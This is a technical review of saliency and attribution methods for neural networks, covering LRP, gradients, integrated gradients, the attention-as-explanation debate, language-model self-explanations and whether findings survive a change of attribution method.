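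The forms of layer-wise relevance propagation that follow only positive contributions can fail in the same setting. Rao and colleagues added two neurons to the network, one carrying the sum of all the activations from the disconnected photographs and the other carrying the negative of that sum. Both feed into the next layer with equal weight, so they cancel and every output stays the same. The rule ignores the negative neuron and sends most of the relevance through the positive one, so nearly all of the map lies on photographs that can't influence the output. Without the added neurons, the same rule located the correct photograph very well.

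The same approach works for ordinary networks, even though they don't have disconnected regions. If two methods give a word very different scores, and both scores are meant to estimate the effect of removing it, we can remove the word and measure the effect. This takes one extra run of the model for a single word. The result applies only to the kind of removal tested, so the baseline has to be fixed beforehand.

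### How much does a method disagree with itself?

A difference between two methods is weak evidence of a real conflict if each method varies as much on its own. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, tested how maps change with settings that researchers often pick arbitrarily. Many methods were highly sensitive to these settings, and for some, changing only the random seed produced a different explanation. Average accuracy over a dataset did not reveal this sensitivity, because it can stay the same while the maps for individual images change.

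In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a single setting can have a large effect. The parameter γ in its γ rule controls how much extra weight positive contributions get. With γ = 0, the rule reduces to the basic ε rule, which equals input times gradient in ReLU networks. With a very large γ, it ignores negative contributions. Rao and colleagues found that localisation was highly sensitive to this parameter. A study that compares "LRP" with input times gradient could therefore find perfect agreement or a sharp conflict depending on the value of γ, which it may not report.

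For methods that use random samples, one can allow for this variation. Let r_AB be the correlation between the scores of methods A and B, and let r_AA and r_BB be the correlations between two independent runs of each method. A standard correction from statistics estimates how well the methods would agree without the random noise:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{r_{AA}\,r_{BB}}}.$$

If two runs of SmoothGrad correlate at 0.64 and integrated gradients gives the same scores every time, then even a perfect underlying match would produce a correlation of only about 0.8, so an observed value of 0.75 would be nearly as high as possible. The formula assumes that the noise in different runs is unrelated. It doesn't cover deliberate choices such as the baseline, which need a separate comparison that runs each method with several reasonable settings.

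Saliency maps also vary with the randomness of training. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, compared image classifiers that differed only in this randomness, such as in their initial weights, and found that the gradients varied considerably between networks. The amount of noise differed among Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT, LIME and SHAP, but with each method, two training runs could produce qualitatively different explanations of the same image. Averaging over many networks removed these artefacts.

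Whether variation between seeds counts as noise depends on the claim. Two networks with equal accuracy may really use different parts of an image, in which case their maps should differ. For an investigation of one deployed model, variation between seeds is irrelevant, and the right comparison is between methods on that model. For a claim about an architecture, a training method or the data, the seed is as arbitrary as the order of the training examples, so the variation counts as noise. Suppose two methods' maps correlate at 0.6 on the same network, while one method's maps correlate at only 0.5 between networks trained with different seeds. A general claim based on a single network is then at greater risk from the choice of seed than from the choice of method.

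## What happens when gradients are the yardstick for other explanations?

Researchers also use gradient scores to judge other kinds of explanation, such as attention weights or a language model's own account of its answer. They reason that an explanation must be unfaithful if it agrees poorly with gradient scores.

### What the inference requires

This follows only if the explanation and the gradient scores are meant to answer the same question, and if the gradient scores are close to the right answer. A standard inequality shows how close they have to be. Let r_EG be the correlation between an explanation and the gradient scores, and r_GT the correlation between the gradient scores and the true effects of the inputs. The explanation's own correlation with the true effects, r_ET, then satisfies

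$$\left|\,r_{ET} - r_{EG}\,r_{GT}\,\right| \le \sqrt{(1-r_{EG}^2)(1-r_{GT}^2)}.$$

An explanation that correlates weakly with the gradient scores may still correlate with the true effects more strongly than the gradient scores do. If the explanation correlates with the gradient scores at 0.2, and the gradient scores correlate with the true effects at 0.6, the correlation between the explanation and the true effects can be anything from −0.66 to 0.90. If the gradient scores correlate with the true effects at 0.95, the explanation's correlation with the true effects can still be as high as 0.50.

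Correlations are not always that high. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares the scores of 116 sparse autoencoder features with the measured effects of steering along each feature. For both SHAP and integrated gradients, the correlation was about 0.26 using a linear model and 0.28 using a small neural network. The correlations may be low partly because these methods measure contribution, while steering tests sensitivity. The linear model's weights, which are its gradient, predicted the direction of the effects better (0.41) than SHAP or integrated gradients did (−0.05).

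*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a definition of faithfulness that would also suit gradients used as a yardstick. The scores must predict the effects of a stated family of interventions within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have covered the altered inputs. Most gradient yardsticks are used without evidence that they meet these conditions.

### Attention weights against gradient scores

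The best-known use of this inference concerns attention weights. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied models with a single attention layer. In these models, an encoder turns the words of a text into vectors, and the attention layer gives each vector a weight. The weights sum to 1, and the model predicts from the weighted sum of the vectors. The main encoder was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, so each vector can carry information from the whole text. For comparison, the study also used an "average" encoder that processes each word separately.

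The tasks were text classification, question answering and natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. For each text, Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with gradient scores and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when each word is deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means that 70% of pairs agree.

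| Task | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, average encoder | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film sentences | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Questions needing two supporting facts | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
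| Natural language inference | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

The ranges cover the different classes in a task. Jain and Wallace concluded that attention weights largely fail to explain the predictions of models with complex encoders.

What they call a gradient is not the vanilla gradient of the word embedding. Their algorithm represents each word as a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the word present and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. It differentiates the output with respect to this vector and keeps the absolute value of the entry for the word present. That entry selects the word's embedding e_t, so by the chain rule the score is

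$$g_t = \left|\,e_t\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial e_t}\right|,$$

which is the absolute value of input times gradient. This yardstick would give no importance to word A in the first section's example, despite its large gradient. The published correlations therefore compare attention with an estimate of contribution, and they might differ for the norm of the vanilla gradient.

Jain and Wallace also held the attention weights fixed while taking the gradient. They wanted to know how the output responds to a word while the model pays it the amount of attention shown in the heatmap. This choice removes any effect a word has by drawing attention to itself or to other words. It also puts the attention weights into the yardstick. Let z = θ · Σ α_s h_s be the model's output before the final sigmoid, with α for the attention weights and θ for the output layer's weights. With α fixed, input times gradient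 for word t is

$$e_t\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial e_t}=\sum_s \alpha_s\;\theta\cdot\left(\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial e_t}\,e_t\right).$$

With the average encoder, h_s depends only on word s, so the sum reduces to the term s = t. Each word's score is then its own attention weight times another factor, so some of the high agreement in the table's middle column comes from the formula itself. With a BiLSTM, the score also includes the attention paid to every other position that word t has influenced. Suppose the encoder carries information from "waste" to the last word of a review, and the model attends to that position. The attention weights correctly show which vector the model used, and the gradient score correctly traces the information back to "waste". Jain and Wallace give much the same explanation for the low BiLSTM correlations.

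Leave-one-out avoids the issue because the model recomputes its attention after each deletion, and leave-one-out scores correlated about as weakly with attention as the gradient scores did. The two sets of scores also agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention, except in natural language inference. This is strong evidence that attention weights don't measure the effects of deleting words. Leave-one-out would have been enough to establish this, and the gradient scores add little because they estimate nearly the same effect.

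Jain and Wallace also tested attention weights without comparing them to another explanation. They shuffled the weights and, separately, searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed a classifier's output by at most 0.01. They often found very different weights. For one negative film review, the model's output was 0.01, and random shuffling typically changed it by 0.006. However, a rise from 0.01 to 0.016 is about half a unit in the logit, so some of this apparent insensitivity to the weights may come from saturation.

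### What the replies changed

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that such results do not rule out attention as an explanation, and proposed four tests of when it can serve as one. Two of their findings do not depend on gradients being right. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), they found that adversarial attention weights perform less reliably than learned ones. They could still train models with alternative weights, which Bastings and Filippova read as a sign that attention is not always faithful.

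Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, compared gradients with attention as ways to rank items, rather than using gradients to evaluate attention. They ranked items by attention weight, by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, and by that gradient times the weight, which is activation times gradient with the attention weight as the activation. For each ranking, they set attention weights to zero one by one in ranked order, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and counted how many removals it took to change the model's decision. A better ranking should need fewer removals.

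For every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking to change the decision in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse. The product often needed slightly fewer still. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient or better, but the product was often the best of the three.

A linear output layer shows why attention alone falls short. If z is again the weighted sum θ · Σ α_s h_s, removing item i and rescaling the other weights lowers the output by

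$$\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(\theta\cdot h_i - z).$$

The attention weight determines only the fraction in front. Suppose three sentences have attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their values of θ · h are 1, 4 and −2, so the output z is 1.6. Removing the most attended sentence raises z to 2.5, because that sentence was weaker evidence than the average. Removing the second lowers z to 0.57. The gradient and the product are both highest for the second sentence, at 4 and 1.2.

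Serrano and Smith explicitly decline to treat gradients as a gold standard. The gold standard in their test would be the smallest set of items whose removal changes the decision, but finding that set takes too much computation. Their result applies to the vectors that enter the attention layer, so it does not show which of the original words the encoder used. Many decisions also changed only after a large share of the items had been removed, so even the better rankings gave long explanations.

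Bastings and Filippova argue that the debate over attention starts from the wrong method. Saliency methods are designed for developers who want to know which input words mattered, and they follow the whole computation from the embeddings to the output. Attention weights describe one step, and by then the vectors may already have mixed information from several words. They find it ironic that researchers judge attention by gradient scores instead of using those scores directly, which takes one extra line of code.

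This is a good argument about what the methods aim to measure, but it doesn't show that any particular saliency method measures it well. Bastings and Filippova don't endorse a specific saliency method, and they mention that some are unreliable. In some of the tests by Jantsch and colleagues, averaged attention beat integrated gradients.

### Do the yardsticks agree with each other?

In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) objected that rank correlation with another method doesn't measure an explanation's quality unless the correct ranking is known. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), the same group reported that saliency methods also correlated poorly with one another, especially on a transformer. For two example texts, the average τ across all methods was 0.01 and 0.05. If accepted saliency methods don't agree with one another, poor agreement with them isn't evidence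 against attention in particular.

The size of the problem depends partly on the agreement measure. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) argues for Pearson correlation over Kendall's τ, because small differences between nearly equal scores can reorder many words. But results still depend on the yardstick, whichever measure is used. In *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), which compares explanations of news summaries, attention weights and DeepLIFT order 75% of feature pairs the same way, while attention weights and LIME agree on only 54%, where chance would give 50%. Attention therefore looks fairly good when judged against DeepLIFT but little better than random when judged against LIME.

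### Language models explaining themselves

The same question arises when a language model identifies which words led to its own answer. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to classify 100 sentences from film reviews and score the importance of every word. They couldn't compute gradients because the model is closed, so they compared ChatGPT's scores with those from occlusion, which deletes one word at a time, and LIME. Every pair of methods disagreed strongly, but no method was clearly more faithful in deletion and retention tests.

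In this case the occlusion scores were a poor yardstick. Huang and colleagues treated the confidence that ChatGPT typed as the model's output, and deleting a single word rarely changed that number. Occlusion scores should by definition match the effects of deleting single words, but their rank correlation with those effects was about zero, because most scores were tied and the researchers broke ties at random. ChatGPT's own scores also had many ties, with fewer than six distinct values per sentence even though the sentences averaged 18 words. Low agreement between two such rankings is weak evidence about whether ChatGPT's explanation was right.

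Like Serrano and Smith, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) treated gradients as a rival explanation in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*. They masked an equal number of words selected by each method and counted how often the model's label changed. The table shows the percentages for Llama-3-8B on inference, fact-checking and guessing a medical occupation from a biography. The first three columns are for models they trained further on the task.

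| Words masked | Inference | Fact-checking | Biographies | Biographies, before further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model | 22.3 | 11.3 | 16.1 | 36.9 |
| Vanilla gradient | 45.0 | 12.3 | 15.2 | 27.0 |
| Input times gradient | 46.0 | 14.0 | 18.8 | 28.8 |
| Attention weights | 29.7 | 11.3 | 10.7 | 21.6 |
| Random | 28.3 | 8.7 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Marked by people | 51.0 | 18.0 | 22.3 | 40.5 |

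Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that saliency methods are more faithful than the model's own account. On the inference task the gap was large, and the words the model named did worse than random ones. On biographies, the model's choice narrowly beat the vanilla gradient and lost to input times gradient, but with only about 100 texts, these gaps amount to a few cases. Before the further training, the model's choice beat both gradient methods by a wider margin. Training a model to output labels may also make it worse at listing important words on request, so the first three columns may partly measure that damage.

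The task can matter as much as the method. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) compared three models' self-explanations with input times gradient. The self-explanations correlated positively with it when the models classified food recalls, where one or two words such as "salmonella" usually decide the answer. They were uncorrelated with it on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over the text. Judged by input times gradient, the self-explanations would therefore look reliable on food recalls and unreliable on film reviews. But when Randl and colleagues masked words in order of importance, input times gradient had no general advantage over the self-explanations, so disagreement with it doesn't show that they are unreliable.

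### When the yardstick decides the verdict

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) tests the yardstick most directly. Two Llama models answered multiple-choice questions and wrote five explanations of each answer. A saliency method then scored how much each word of the question contributed to the answer and, separately, to the text of each explanation. A high Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores means that the answer and the explanation drew on the same words. The table gives the average correlations.

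| Questions | Model | LIME | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA (common sense) | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| ECQA | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| ARC-Easy | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.18 | 0.41 |

The explanations match the answers two to four times as well when measured with integrated gradients as when measured with LIME. Cosine similarity reverses the order for the larger model, and on ECQA it is 0.08 with LIME and 0.02 with integrated gradients. A claim that a model's explanations are "moderately consistent" with its answers therefore has no fixed meaning unless it specifies both the saliency method and the agreement measure.

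LIME and integrated gradients also disagree about which explanations are best, which makes their difference in level matter more. Across 10,880 ECQA questions, they picked the same best explanation about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement, but with five explanations to choose from, random rankings would give exactly 20% and 60%. On this evidence, which of a model's explanations is judged most faithful depends on the method used to judge them.

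Some of the mismatch could arise because Admoni and colleagues ran LIME on a speed-optimised version of each model and integrated gradients on the original. The larger model's accuracy on ECQA was 71% with one version and 67% with the other, so the two versions sometimes gave different answers.

Admoni and colleagues also trained the models to prefer explanations that a given method scored as consistent. With integrated gradients, this raised the smaller model's average correlation on ECQA from 0.37 to 0.42. When they used LIME to measure a model trained this way, the correlation stayed at 0.19. They argue that the training did not just exploit quirks of one method, because cosine similarity also rose. But correlation and cosine similarity use the same saliency scores, so a quirk in those scores could raise both.

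*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trains the model to give a saliency method's top word as its explanation. It calls these target explanations "pseudo-faithful" and acknowledges that no ground truth exists. If the saliency method picks the wrong word, the model learns to repeat the error, and its explanation will still agree with that method.

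Perturbation methods, which alter the input and rerun the model, have a different bias. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, asked three language models whether pairs of records from ten datasets described the same thing. The models' self-explanations were unstable and only weakly faithful, while LEMON, a relative of LIME, and CERTA, which swaps in values from other records, were much more trustworthy. However, the faithfulness test masks features and measures how far performance falls, so it favours methods that obtain their scores by changing features. When Teofili and colleagues used the self-explanations to decide which changes to try, they obtained explanations of similar quality for as little as a tenth of the cost.

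### Checking an account without a saliency method

One can also test a model's explanation by checking whether it correctly predicts the model's behaviour. Randl and colleagues prompted models to change their own answers by editing each text as little as possible, then ran them on the edited texts. For film reviews, the two larger models' edits changed the answer about 95% of the time. For food recalls, no model exceeded 41%. Llama 3, for instance, replaced "salmonella" with "e. coli", which belongs to the same hazard class. It had identified the right word but wrongly predicted that the replacement would change its answer, a mistake that a heatmap comparison would have missed.

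*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) applies the same principle to explanations in ordinary prose. A predictor guesses how the model will answer an altered version of a question, after seeing the model's original answer with or without the explanation. The gain in accuracy from seeing the explanation measures how much it reveals. The explanations helped, although they misled more often about some features, such as radiation therapy in a task on the recurrence of breast cancer. The result depends on which altered questions are chosen and how skilled the predictor is, but the guesses are checked against the model's actual answers to new questions.

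## Do findings about a model survive a change of saliency method?

Researchers usually compute saliency scores to support a broader claim, such as that one network is more stable than another or that a model relies on certain brain regions. Such a claim can hold when the saliency method changes even if many individual scores change, or fail even if the two methods are closely related. Several studies have repeated their analysis with another method, with results ranging from a reversed ranking to a finding that mostly held.

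### A reversed ranking of networks

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, measured how much a network's heatmaps change during fine-tuning. They trained three image classifiers, already pretrained on ordinary photographs, to sort chest X-rays into five classes, including normal, tuberculosis and COVID-19. They kept most of each network frozen for the first ten passes through the data, then let the earlier layers learn too for the next ten. They compared each X-ray's heatmap from pass 8 with its heatmap from pass 19. They used only the 2,430 of the 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly both times, so a changed heatmap can't reflect a corrected mistake.

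To measure stability, they rescaled every heatmap to run from 0 to 1 and marked all positions above 0.2. They then divided the area marked in both heatmaps by the area marked in at least one. This ratio, known as intersection over union (IoU), is 1 if the marked region stays the same. They also computed the correlation between the two heatmaps, without applying a cutoff.

| Network | IoU, LayerCAM | IoU, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
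|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

Measured by IoU, InceptionV3 is the most stable network with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 is the most stable with Grad-CAM++. A study that used only one of these methods would therefore have recommended a different network depending on which it chose. ResNet50V2 is the least stable with both methods, although the paper calls the change a complete reversal.

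ResNet50V2's last place is also in doubt, because by correlation it is the most stable network with both methods. Elangovan and Ting treat IoU as the primary measure and describe ResNet50V2 as a failure under both methods, but here the ranking depends more on the stability measure than on the saliency method.

IoU also depends on how large the marked regions are. If one region is twice the size of the other, their IoU can't exceed 0.5, even if both have the same centre. Under Grad-CAM++, fine-tuning made ResNet50V2's heatmaps much more concentrated and InceptionV3's more spread out, while DenseNet201's hardly changed. Part of the lost overlap may therefore come from regions that shrank or grew in place. The centre of InceptionV3's heatmaps also moved further under Grad-CAM++ than under LayerCAM, so the change in size doesn't fully explain its lost overlap. Tuberculosis makes up 4.2% of the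 test images but gets 53% of the weight in the averages, because the researchers weighted each class by its rarity.

LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are similar methods. Both in effect multiply activations by positive gradients, and they differ mainly in whether each position or each whole feature map gets its own weight. The result is strong evidence that this difference can change which network looks best, but it doesn't show how the networks would rank under the vanilla gradient, integrated gradients or ablation.

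### When two methods share the input factor

In *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation*, Rahman, Shuva and colleagues (2026) predicted children's cognitive test scores from brain scans. They trained separate networks on structural scans, scans taken at rest and scans taken during a task, and applied three saliency methods to each network. For every input feature, they averaged the signed scores over the test participants and then took the absolute value.

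Integrated gradients and input times gradient had a correlation of at least 0.96 with each other in every configuration selected for detailed analysis. The signed vanilla gradient had little or no positive correlation with either of them. In one configuration, which predicted crystallised cognition (accumulated knowledge), its correlation with integrated gradients was −0.35. The ranking of features therefore survives a change between integrated gradients and input times gradient, but not a change to the signed vanilla gradient.

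The two that agree are weak confirmation of each other. With a zero baseline, both multiply the same input value by a gradient, and only the gradient differs. On a logarithmic scale, the product becomes a sum:

$$\log|x_j g_j| = \log|x_j| + \log|g_j|.$$

Let V_x be the variance of log|x_j| across features, and suppose two methods use gradients whose logarithms each have variance V_g. If these gradients are unrelated to each other and to the inputs, the correlation between the two methods' log scores is still

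$$\frac{V_x}{V_x+V_g}.$$

If V_x is four times V_g, the correlation is 0.8 even though the gradients are unrelated. A more informative check would remove the shared factor and compare the gradient at the input with the average gradient along the path.

Rahman and colleagues' averaging of their scores probably strengthens the effect. They standardised the imaging features, so each has a mean of about zero in the training data. In a linear model with weights w, the average score of feature j under both methods is w_j times the feature's mean among the test participants. Suppose one feature has a weight of 5 and a test mean of 0.01, and another has a weight of 1 and a test mean of 0.2. The average products are 0.05 and 0.2, so the second feature ranks first, mainly because the test participants differed from the training participants on it. The vanilla gradient gives the first feature a score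 five times as high as the second's. The real networks are non-linear, so their scores also reflect how the gradient varies between participants, but the averaging could still explain much of the split. Taking absolute values before averaging would have prevented positive and negative scores from cancelling.

Rahman and colleagues describe the agreement as a sensitivity result that doesn't validate the explanations. Even agreement among all three methods could mislead. In all 27 of their summaries, scanner identity was the highest-ranked covariate (an input other than the regional brain measurements). But they encoded the scanner as one column per device and summed the columns' scores, while age had only one column. This favours the scanner whichever saliency method supplies the scores, so changing the method couldn't reveal the problem.

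### Important features that don't recur

The most thorough of these method swaps concerns sparse autoencoder features. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on the same activations with different random seeds and checked whether the most important features appeared in every run. They counted a feature as shared if another run contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. They measured a feature's importance mainly by how much the language model's loss rose when they set the feature to zero.

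In GPT-2, 46.6% of all features had a match in another run, but only 5.5% of the 50 most important ones did. Delisle and Tan trace this to massive activations, a few enormous values that make most of the variance lie along a single direction. An autoencoder can rebuild that direction from many different sets of features, and each run learns a different set. The parts of these features that point elsewhere cancel each other out. Deleting one feature disturbs the cancellation and damages the model, so features specific to one run rank near the top.

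They then repeated the analysis with three other measures of importance. Mean ablation replaces a feature's activation with its average, and the other two measures use gradients. The table gives the percentage of the top 50 features that recurred.

| Model | All features | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Activation times gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 12.5 | 7.0 |
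| Pythia-70M | 47.0 | 47.5 | 46.0 | 53.5 | 44.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 49.0 | 13.0 | 10.0 | 17.0 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.4 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2 | 39.5 | 39.5 | 17.0 | 11.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1 | 87.0 | 86.5 | 45.5 | 34.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1 | 92.0 | 95.0 | 16.0 | 31.0 |

In six of the nine models, the most important features recur much less often than ordinary ones under all four measures, so the main finding held. The figures changed most for the two Gemma models. With ablation, their important features recur more often than ordinary ones, and the paper presents these models as free of the problem. With either gradient method, the important features recur less often than ordinary ones, so the claim that Gemma is unaffected did not hold. The figure for Llama-3.1-8B also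 fell by more than half.

This comparison changes how effects are added up as well as the saliency method. The ablation scores measure the net change in the loss, but the gradient scores sum absolute values over tokens. A feature that lowers the loss by 0.5 on one token and raises it by 0.5 on another has a net effect of 0 and an absolute total of 1. The two rankings can therefore pick different features even when the gradient predicts every effect correctly, which may explain part of the change in Gemma. Numerical error may also contribute a little, because some of the integrated gradients runs for Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B failed the paper's convergence checks.

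Delisle and Tan also propose removing the dominant direction before training the autoencoder as a remedy. This raised recurrence for every model under both gradient methods. But for Gemma-2-9B with activation times gradient, recurrence rose only from 16.0% to 46.5%, below the 60.6% for all features in the autoencoder trained after this removal.

Changing the baseline affected the finding more than changing from ablation to gradients. Delisle and Tan replaced a feature's activation with values drawn at random from the same feature on other texts, instead of setting it to zero. When they did this at every token, including those where the feature was off, 4.0% of GPT-2's top 50 features recurred. When they changed the feature only where it was active, and only to other positive values, 83.0% recurred. The second rule reverses the finding in GPT-2, since 83.0% is far above the 46.6% for all features.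 In Pythia-1.4B the finding held under both rules, at 0.0% and 27.5%.

A likely reason is that some of these features take nearly the same value whenever they are active. Swapping one such value for another changes the activation very little, while setting it to zero removes the feature's whole contribution. Zeroing then measures the effect of the feature's presence, which is what the GPT-2 finding is about, while swapping measures the effect of its exact value.

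### General conclusions and individual cases

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, found that the apparent faithfulness of an explanation depends on how one removes the tokens it ranks low. In tests on seven language models, they kept the top 20% of tokens and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. They then compared the result with 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the share of random selections that the explanation beats, so 50% is chance.

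They first established this in English and, using attention weights as the explanation, in six other languages. The conclusion held when they repeated the multilingual analysis with gradients, but some individual results changed. For Mistral in Arabic, attention had a win rate of 72.6% and the gradient had 39.9%, so explanations of this model beat chance only when attention was used.

The English results show a similar pattern. With deletion, explanations did worse than random in 18 of 56 configurations, of which 14 used gradients and four used attention. The effect of the removal method also depended on the explanation. The largest effect was for Llama 3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, where replacing tokens instead of deleting them lowered the win rate for attention from 86.4% to 42.6%, while the win rate for the gradient went from 83.7% to 83.4%.

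The general conclusion is only that the removal method matters in some configurations. It held when the saliency method changed because those configurations can differ between saliency methods. A claim about a particular model and task needs to be tested separately with another saliency method.

*Deep Model Transferability from Attribution Maps* (2019) shows a similar contrast. It uses the similarity of networks' saliency maps to estimate how well a network trained for one task would transfer to another. For every saliency method, the estimates barely changed when the images changed. Vanilla gradients gave somewhat different results from the other methods, and the family tree of tasks built from them tended to split the tasks about two-dimensional image structure into two groups. Repeating the analysis on new images with the same method would not have revealed this difference.

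### Training networks to produce better maps

These studies all changed the saliency method and kept the network the same. Other researchers train the network itself to produce better maps. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including penalties on the gradient, constraints on explanations, and adversarial training, which often makes gradients look sharper and sparser. Applying a different saliency method to such a network can help show whether training changed the evidence it uses or only improved its maps under the method used in training.

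Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, describes an early version called "right for the right reasons". A person marks the input features that should not matter, such as the background of a photograph. Training then adds a penalty to the usual classification loss:

$$\lambda\sum_d A_d\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\sum_k \log p_k\right)^2,$$

where A_d is 1 for a marked feature and 0 otherwise, p_k is the probability of class k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ross chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant features instead of enlarging those of relevant ones, because even a relevant feature should have a small gradient when the input is far from the decision boundary.

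With two classes, the gradient inside this penalty equals (1 − 2p)(∇S₁ − ∇S₀), where p is the probability of class 1 and S₀ and S₁ are the logits. This gradient is almost as large as ∇S₁ − ∇S₀ when the prediction is confident, but it is zero at p = 0.5. The penalty therefore has no effect on the most uncertain examples, even if the network responds strongly to the background. A later method, GradMask, avoids this by penalising the gradient of the difference between the two logits.

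In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks with both penalties and evaluated them with three saliency methods. They built two chest X-ray datasets, each with a misleading clue. In one, 90% of the sick patients in the training data came from one hospital dataset and 90% of the healthy ones from another, and the test data reversed this. In the other, the clue was the direction from which the X-ray was taken. They then measured how much the highest-scoring pixels overlapped with the region where the evidence should be.

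The table gives averages over ten training runs. AUC measures accuracy on the test data, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last three columns give the overlap as IoU.

| Clue and training | AUC | Vanilla gradient | Integrated gradients | Ablation of image patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Hospital, GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Direction, ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
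| Direction, GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Direction, ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

For the hospital clue, GradMask improved the overlap under all three methods, though only about half as much under ablation as under the vanilla gradient. For the direction clue, it raised overlap by 0.07 under the vanilla gradient, by 0.03 under integrated gradients, and not at all under ablation. The vanilla gradient is close to what the training optimised. Saturation could produce this pattern, because a network can satisfy a gradient penalty by making its output flat around each training image, while its prediction still fails when the penalised region is removed.

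Better predictions can also come with worse maps, as the last row shows. ActDiff trains the network, without using saliency, to represent an image the same way whether or not its background pixels are shuffled. For the direction clue, it had the highest AUC of any approach, but its maps overlapped less with the marked region than the ordinary network's did. Viviano and colleagues conclude that saliency maps may be unreliable for diagnosing why a model generalises poorly.

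Similarly, the gains that Admoni and colleagues achieved in language models under integrated gradients did not carry over to LIME. They suggest that saliency methods capture complementary aspects of a model's reasoning, but the gains would also fail to carry over if training had exploited quirks of one method.

In a third example, *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) trained a ResNet-50 to identify three types of brain tumour in MRI images of 233 patients. An extra training objective rewarded consistency under transformations. For example, flipping an image should also flip its Grad-CAM map. The training never used the outlines of the tumours.

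| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring pixel lies in the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of the map's score inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The maps located tumours better, but the three faithfulness measures moved in different directions. Akter and colleagues therefore advise against treating better localisation as better faithfulness.

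The insertion and deletion results conflict less than they seem to. Insertion reverses the deletion test by restoring the highest-scoring pixels first. Both measures average the class probability over altered images, so a network that is more confident about incomplete images gets a higher score on both, which counts as better on insertion but worse on deletion. The difference between the two scores is 0.37 for both networks, which suggests that the maps' overall faithfulness did not change.

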